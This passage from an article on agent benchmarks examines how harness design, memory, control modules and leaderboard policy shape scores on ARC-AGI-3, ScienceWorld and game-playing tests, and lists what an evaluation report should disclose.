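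| Version | RHAE |
|---|---|
| Full Schema | 72.9% |
| No testing against past observations | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
| Prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No checks while carrying out a plan | 52.4% |

The four losses add up to 59 points, so removing all four components would leave a score of 14% if their effects were additive. But the components depend on each other. For example, the harness needs a program to search.

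An agent with a program but no checks during execution scored six points lower than one with no program. The difference could be chance, but a plausible reason is that the agent without checks kept following plans after a prediction had failed, and 58% of its actions came after such a failure. Rodionov also found that requiring a program without verification lowered the score in three of four settings.

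The baselines in these two studies are hard to reconcile. Zeng and colleagues measured 57.4% for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and 91.8% for Schema, both using GPT-5.6 Sol at xhigh effort. Rodionov's text agent also ran in Codex, with the same model, effort and games, but scored 92.3%. Rodionov prompted it to write down the rules, analyse failed attempts and look for missed clues when it was stuck. Much of Schema's advantage over Codex could come from giving the baseline too little guidance, although the two studies may have used different limits on actions or time.

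Other teams, including one at NVIDIA, have built similar agents for ARC-AGI-3. Their systems differ in too many ways for their scores to isolate the effect of any one component.

### Memory against control in ScienceWorld

Meneses dos Santos and Oliveira (2026), in *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents*, tested two additions to a baseline agent in a complete two-by-two design on ScienceWorld, a text simulation of school science experiments. In the baseline, a small model proposes actions and a larger one, Qwen2.5-7B, plans when necessary. The additions are a memory of earlier episodes and a control module, which blocks invalid actions before they reach the environment, detects when the agent is stuck, and can then request a short list of corrective actions from a critic.

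| Result | Baseline | Memory | Control | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 24.0% | 26.9% | 41.3% | 43.2% |
| Score, all tasks | 51.7 | 53.8 | 64.3 | 64.6 |
| Score, short tasks | 57.7 | 66.4 | 81.5 | 80.1 |
| Score, medium tasks | 45.2 | 47.2 | 48.4 | 49.7 |
| Score, long tasks | 50.9 | 47.8 | 61.6 | 61.7 |

Control during execution mattered much more than memory. On short tasks, memory raised the score by 8.7 points without control and lowered it by 1.4 points with control, so an ablation that only removed memory from the full agent would have missed the benefit.

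The agents with memory did poorly, even though Meneses dos Santos and Oliveira had filled that memory with 60 practice episodes from the same kinds of task. The agents without memory never saw those episodes.

The control module also blocked about 20 actions per episode, mostly invalid ones, and blocked actions didn't use up steps. The baseline's invalid actions did use up steps, so part of the gain from control came from a larger step budget. The critic stepped in only about 1.3 times per episode, so the filter probably contributed more to the gain, but confirming that would require a test with the filter alone.

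Raising the limit on critic calls from three to six lowered the overall score from 64.3 to 53.0, nearly cancelling the benefit of control. On short tasks, the score fell by 19 points, which is hard to explain. Under the original limit, the critic made an average of only 0.67 effective calls per short episode, so at most 22% of those episodes can have had three. The higher limit should not have affected the rest, unless ineffective calls also counted towards it. Random variation or some other change between the runs probably explains part of the drop.

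A critic that uses only the agent's own history, as in the planning study, seems much less useful than a check against the environment. Both Schema and the ScienceWorld agent gained most from checks that compare the agent's plans with what the environment allows or with what happened. This pattern is plausible but not established, because the environments and models differ too much.

### Tuning an architecture for one model

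Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *ORAK*, tested 15 models on 12 video games, including StarCraft II, Minecraft and Pokémon Red. For each game, they chose the strategy that worked best for GPT-4o as the default and used it for all 15 models.

The default strategy gives GPT-4o an advantage. In Ace Attorney, GPT-4o scored 85.3 with reflection, the default, and between 49.9 and 52.8 with the other three strategies. GPT-5 scored 59.1 with reflection. We can't tell whether GPT-5 is worse at the game or would have scored higher with another strategy. Over all 12 games, the two models had the same average rank, 3.6, which is surprising given how much newer GPT-5 is.

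Several of GPT-4o's leaderboard scores are identical to its scores in the comparison of strategies. The runs used to choose the default seem to count towards its ranking as well, so GPT-4o also benefits from any luck in those runs.

Park and colleagues also tested planning and reflection separately and together. GPT-4o's average rank improved from 3.3 with neither to 2.2 with both. The much smaller Llama 3.2 3B barely improved, from 6.4 to 6.1, and its best rank was 5.6 with reflection alone. In the farming game Stardew Valley, GPT-4o scored 34.5 with neither module, 15.6 with reflection, 54.9 with planning and 81.4 with both. Reflection seems to have lowered the score when used alone but raised it when added to planning, although scores varied a lot between runs.

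### Does the architecture matter more than the model?

In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed public results for 18 models on agent benchmarks covering coding, web browsing and scientific work. Price and benchmark alone accounted for about 52% of the variance in scores. Adding the harness improved the fit more than adding the model. On GAIA, two harnesses produced such different rankings that a given pair of models had only a 58% chance of keeping its order.

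Controlling for price affects this result by removing part of the advantage of better models, which usually cost more. Most of the harnesses ran on only one benchmark, so it is hard to separate the effect of a harness from that of its benchmark. Gundlach and colleagues adjusted for average differences between benchmarks, but a harness designed for one benchmark may not help elsewhere.

In the planning study, by contrast, scores varied more between models than between prompting strategies or architectures. Offline success ranged from 17% to 61% between models, averaged over prompting strategies, and from 28% to 48% between strategies, averaged over models. Online success ranged from 5% to 37% between models and from 19% to 23% between architectures.

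Part of the disagreement is about whether to measure success or cost. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on 50 software tasks. For the same model, success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, but the tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. An evaluation that measures only success could therefore miss a large difference in what users pay for tokens.

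Whether the model or the architecture affects scores more also depends on which models and architectures a study includes. The two ARC-AGI-3 studies used the same 25 games and reached opposite answers. In Zeng and colleagues' study, moving from the basic harness to Schema raised scores from 1–20% to 86–99%, while models in the same harness differed by less than 20 points. In Rodionov's main study, a better model and more effort raised the average score from 34% to 73%, while the four versions of the agent differed by at most 15 points. But the basic harness provides no code or other tools, whereas all of Rodionov's agents could run code and keep files.

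Architecture probably matters most when a harness lacks something the task requires, such as a readable board or a record of what the agent has learned. Once every agent has those basics, further modules probably add less and the model matters more. This would explain both the large gaps between ARC-AGI-3 harnesses and the small ones between prompting strategies, but no one has tested it directly across these environments.

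A direct test would run several models in several architectures, from a minimal harness to a well-equipped one, on the same tasks. Each model-architecture pair would get the same amount of tuning on separate tasks, and the tester would repeat the runs at several budgets. At a single budget, running four models in four architectures three times on each of 25 games would take 1,200 games. At the $8 per game that GPT-5.6 Sol's own harness cost, that comes to about $9,600, though more expensive models could multiply the total.

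## Which setup a leaderboard should report

Whoever runs a leaderboard has to choose a harness for the models, and that choice can decide which model comes first. The table shows three models' scores on ARC-AGI-3 in late 2026.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

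Most of these figures come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. Fable's 97.7% comes from ARC Prize's *Results* table, which doesn't list the harness. It is presumably a Provider Adapter score, because it is so far above the model's Standard score. Fable and Astra each lead in one harness. The gap between them is 31 points in the Standard harness and less than 3 points when the models keep their earlier reasoning.

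### Three positions

One position is that every model should get the same minimal harness. Scores are then comparable between providers and over time, because the harness doesn't change whenever a company releases a new feature. They also depend less on human engineering. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation says it wants to measure the model's intelligence, not that of the people who designed a system for the benchmark. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, François Chollet, who designed ARC-AGI-3 and co-founded ARC Prize, argued that ordinary people can solve the games without instructions or tools, so a general AI shouldn't need special help either.

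However, identical treatment can handicap some models more than others, for example if a model learned in training to rely on its earlier reasoning. A minimal harness also can't control everything around the model. The foundation gives the models no tools, but it acknowledges that a provider could run its own behind the API.

Another position is that each model should run with its provider's general-purpose settings. Customers use these settings, so the score is a better guide to the performance they will get. Another argument is that this setup is fairer. The people who set the human baseline remembered their reasoning from one move to the next, so a harness that deletes a model's reasoning imposes a handicap they didn't have.

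The most permissive position is to accept any system. A test with a minimal harness can badly underestimate what people will be able to do with a model once they have built good software around it. The foundation agrees that research on harnesses is economically valuable, and expects the most general ideas to end up inside the models. Its example is chain of thought, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 before OpenAI built it into its o1 model.

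An open contest shows what the best available system can do, but little about the model inside it. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of ARC Prize's competition. The system ran a compressed open-weight model for nine hours on a single graphics card, with no internet access. Frieder credits the score to many design, inference and training choices rather than to any single component.

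### ARC Prize's policy through 2026

When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March, its official leaderboard tested every model with the same short prompt and no tools. Custom harnesses went on a separate community leaderboard, where developers report their own scores and ARC Prize doesn't check them by default.

OpenAI objected on July 29, after GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official leaderboard. Turning on retained reasoning and compaction had nearly tripled the model's score on the public games, and OpenAI recommended that people compare models using tests with those settings.

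The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Chollet, in his reply, ruled out harnesses that are "custom-made to solve the benchmark" or contain knowledge of its format. He accepted general API settings if the company hadn't developed them for ARC-AGI-3 and all API users could use them. He conceded that different settings for different providers create "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if the settings and costs were clearly reported.

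The original harness may also not have treated providers equally. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older type of API that lacked features Claude's API already offered. If so, the harness gave Claude an advantage even though every model got the same prompt.

When GPT-6 Astra was released in September, ARC Prize began publishing Standard and Provider Adapter results separately because, in its view, the two harnesses measure different things. It also tested Astra in a third setup, PRO-LONG, which let the model run code. It treats the PRO-LONG result as the performance of the model and its tools together, since the human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

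Separate labels for each setup don't help if people quote scores without them. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reported that many news stories, including TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%. ARC Prize's results table makes the same mistake easy, because it lists 99.95% for GPT-6 and 7.78% for GPT-5.6 in a single column.

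### The parity problem

Anyone can check whether a setting is available to all API users, as Chollet's rule requires, but outsiders can't easily tell why a company developed it. A provider could tune its context management on puzzle games and still satisfy the letter of the rule by releasing it to everyone.

An open-weight model may have no provider settings to use if its developer has no API. Under its *Official Testing Policy*, ARC Prize tests such a model through another company's API, so the Provider Adapter score could depend on which company hosts the model and what context management that company offers.

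Parity matters less if a leaderboard shows both scores. Readers might conclude from the Provider Adapter column alone that the best models are about equal, or from the Standard column alone that Gemini 4 Argon can't solve half of the benchmark. The Standard harness now separates the top models much better, but all three score at least 97% when they keep their reasoning. Their Standard scores therefore probably differ more because of how well they cope with losing that reasoning, including how well they write notes, than because of whether they can work out the games.

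### Does a hand-made harness work on new games?

The foundation bases its case against custom harnesses partly on an experiment. It hired researchers to build harnesses using three games (ls20, ft09 and vc33), then tested them on the full public set, which the researchers couldn't see. A harness from Duke University let the model write Python code to search and transform the record of its past actions. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without this harness and 97.1% with it. On bp35, it scored 0% with or without the harness. The foundation concluded that success on games the builders have seen doesn't carry over to games they haven't.

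The Decoder describes tr87, where the score was 97.1%, as a known environment, and the game where it was 0% as an unfamiliar one. But tr87 isn't one of the three games that the foundation says the researchers worked with. If it was new to the Duke team, the harness succeeded on one new game and failed on another, so it transferred unevenly. Two games are very little evidence either way. Average scores for all the seen and unseen games would be a better test of the foundation's conclusion.

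The experiment does support another of its conclusions, that the model could read the frames and use the API, because the model could hardly have scored 97.1% without doing both.

Later results suggest that this type of harness can work on new games. ARC Prize tests systems on hidden games, and Tufa Labs won the competition's first milestone prize with a small open-weight model that plays by writing and running Python. ARC Prize compares this system to the Duke harness. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs later won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%.

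It can also be hard to tell whether a harness was built for a benchmark. Symbolica, a company that makes software for building agents, tested a harness in which one agent delegates play to helpers and receives only short summaries. In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, the forum user lairv relayed the developers' claim that the harness wasn't specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and pointed to its prompts. Both could be partly right, since delegation is a general method but a prompt can still contain advice about one benchmark.

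### From 30% to 100% with the same model?

In August, NVIDIA reported that its AVO agent had scored 100% on the public games with Claude Opus 5. Opus 5 scored about 30% in ARC Prize's own test. AVO (Agentic Variation Operators) is a coding agent that NVIDIA first used to speed up programs for graphics chips. It has a persistent memory and a supervisor that redirects it when it gets stuck.

NVIDIA says in its subtitle that AVO raised the model's score from 30% to 100%, but explains further down that these numbers don't measure AVO's contribution. The two tests used different reasoning settings, tools, memory, context management and games. AVO played the 25 public games, whereas ARC Prize's leaderboard uses 55 semi-private ones.

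Anyone can play the public games, read their code and build a harness around them. To show how little a public score can mean, ARC Prize released a program that gets 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. It doesn't publish the semi-private games, although it has to send their frames to model providers during testing. Another 55 games are fully private and are used for the competition.

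It isn't clear whether the public or the private games are harder. The foundation's technical report from April describes the private games as significantly more difficult, but ARC Prize's testing policy calls the public ones harder. So we can't correct for the change of games by assuming it made AVO's task easier.

A controlled comparison would run Opus 5 in AVO and in the Standard harness, on the same games and at the same reasoning effort. The harness would probably make a large difference, but AVO's particular design may not be the reason, since several quite different harnesses can evidently take Opus 5 to scores at or near 100%. AVO used 6,624 actions, almost the same number as Lehmann and colleagues' agent, which also reached 100% with Opus 5. VISTA completed all 183 levels in 7,542 actions, and Strands Agents, a maker of agent software, reports a score of 99.95%.

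### Pokémon with different aids

Models are hard to compare when each runs in a different harness, as public Pokémon playthroughs showed in spring 2025. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, while Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had got only partway through the nearly identical Pokémon Red. But Gemini's harness included a text map of explored areas and helper agents for finding routes and solving boulder puzzles. Claude's harness had simpler navigation aids, so viewers couldn't tell how much of Gemini's lead came from the model.

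By July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, in what OpenAI calls a vision-only harness. Ranking these runs by how far each model got would mix differences between the models with differences in the aids and games. Finishing with fewer aids is harder, but the playthroughs don't show how much harder.

A harness can reduce this problem by having the model build its own aids, which then reflect what the model learned during play or in training instead of a developer's knowledge of the game. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system that starts with no stored memory or hand-made tools. While playing, the model saves facts, writes reusable programs and creates helper agents. A separate model call, the Refiner, regularly rereads the record of play and revises the prompt, saved facts, programs and helper agents without restarting the game. In Pokémon Red and Emerald,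 this system reached early and middle milestones about as efficiently as a hand-made harness.

Karten and colleagues then tested the system with Gemini 3.1 Pro on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. They compared it with Hermes, another agent that can save skills, giving both agents the same model and a matched interface to the games.

| Result | Continual Harness | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| RHAE | 20.54% | 8.25% |
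| Levels completed | 64 | 70 |
| Actions on completed levels, relative to the human baseline | 1.48 times | 15.30 times |
| Cost | $774 | $5,674 |

Continual Harness completed fewer levels than Hermes but scored more than twice as high, because RHAE gives almost no credit for very slow solutions. Saved programs produced 62% of Continual Harness's actions. Hermes mostly rewrote similar code each time and almost never saved it.

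The costs are less comparable than the scores. Continual Harness stopped a game after five times the human baseline on any level, while Hermes could continue for up to 10,000 actions, so some of Hermes's spending went on play that Continual Harness would have cut off. Each agent played each game only once. The 12-point gap in scores would be just large enough to be significant if both agents varied as much between runs as Sol did in its own harness.

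Continual Harness also shows why Chollet's line is hard to draw. Its developers designed it for Pokémon and made three changes for ARC-AGI-3, including running the Refiner whenever the agent finished a level or lost. That uses knowledge of how the games work, though far less than a hand-written strategy would.

### Private test sets and memorised games

Models have another advantage at Pokémon, because their training data may include walkthroughs, which are common online. Testers can look for memorisation, as lmgame-Bench does with Super Mario Bros and Ace Attorney, but it is hard to remove completely.

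New games are a better safeguard against memorisation. OpenAI cites a run in which Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a card game released after the model's knowledge cutoff. The model can't have memorised the game in training, though it could have learned a lot from the first Slay the Spire.

Private test sets prevent models from memorising the exact tasks. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), ARC Prize reports state-of-the-art scores only on its semi-private and private sets for this reason. But a private set doesn't help much if its tasks closely resemble public ones. A company can have a model generate and solve millions of similar tasks, check the answers, and train the model on the reasoning that led to correct ones. The trained model may then solve the private tasks with little ability to adapt.

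The foundation believes something like this happened with its earlier benchmarks, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, the prompt contained numbers and didn't mention colours or the benchmark's name. The model's reasoning nevertheless referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, the colours ARC-AGI uses for those numbers. This is good evidence that the model had seen ARC-AGI data in training, but it doesn't show how much that raised its score.

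For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation kept most games private and gave them mostly different mechanics from the public ones. There are more than four private games for each public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for each private one. As a practical test of novelty, the developers considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

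Outside researchers can't repeat a test on hidden games, and every run through a commercial API risks a leak. ARC Prize requires providers not to retain the data, and plans a new version of the benchmark about once a year. It also treats a narrowing gap between public and semi-private scores as a possible sign of leakage. This check works only if public scores are normally higher. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize expects semi-private scores to be higher, in which case a leak would widen the gap. The comparison also stops being useful once a model scores close to 100% on both sets.

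### What to disclose

ARC Prize already publishes much of what readers need, including model configurations, tool use, costs at retail prices and replays of individual runs. If it leaves out a reasoning level, its policy is to say so and explain why. A complete account of a test would include the following:

- **Tasks.** Which games the agent played, whether they were public, and which version, since a change of games can look like progress.
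- **Model and effort.** The exact model, its reasoning effort and the results at every effort level tried. TNW reports that OpenAI's draft announcement gave Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6% and the published version gave 99.99%. Those figures are close to ARC Prize's results at maximum and high effort, so OpenAI may simply have switched to the better run.
- **Prompt.** The full text, with any worked examples or advice, and how many other prompts the tester tried.
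- **State representation.** Whether the model received text, images or both, and what the encoder computed for it.
- **Actions and tools.** The commands available, how many the model could send at once, whether it could run code or search the web, and what happened after an invalid reply.
- **Memory.** What the harness kept between steps, when it deleted or summarised material, and whether anything carried over from earlier games.
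- **Limits.** The maximum number of actions, model calls, hours and dollars, and how many runs reached each limit.
- **Scoring.** The formula, the source of the human baseline and the score from random play. Raw action counts and completed levels let readers calculate other measures.
- **Repetition.** The number of runs, how much their scores varied, and any runs the tester left out.
- **Cost.** Tokens and money. Astra's best run cost about $342 for each of the 55 semi-private games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.
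- **People involved.** Who built and configured the harness, which of the test games they had seen, and who could block publication. METR (2026) set a good example in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. It disclosed that OpenAI had supplied a guide to setting up the harness and that the company's communications and legal team had to approve the post.
- **Code and transcripts.** Enough for someone else to repeat the test on public games, and to check whether low scores came from bad play or from replies that the harness couldn't read.

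A leaderboard row has room only for the essentials, but it can link to the rest. For Astra's best run, the row would read: GPT-6 Astra, high effort, semi-private games, Provider Adapter harness, one run, 99.9% RHAE, $18,817.
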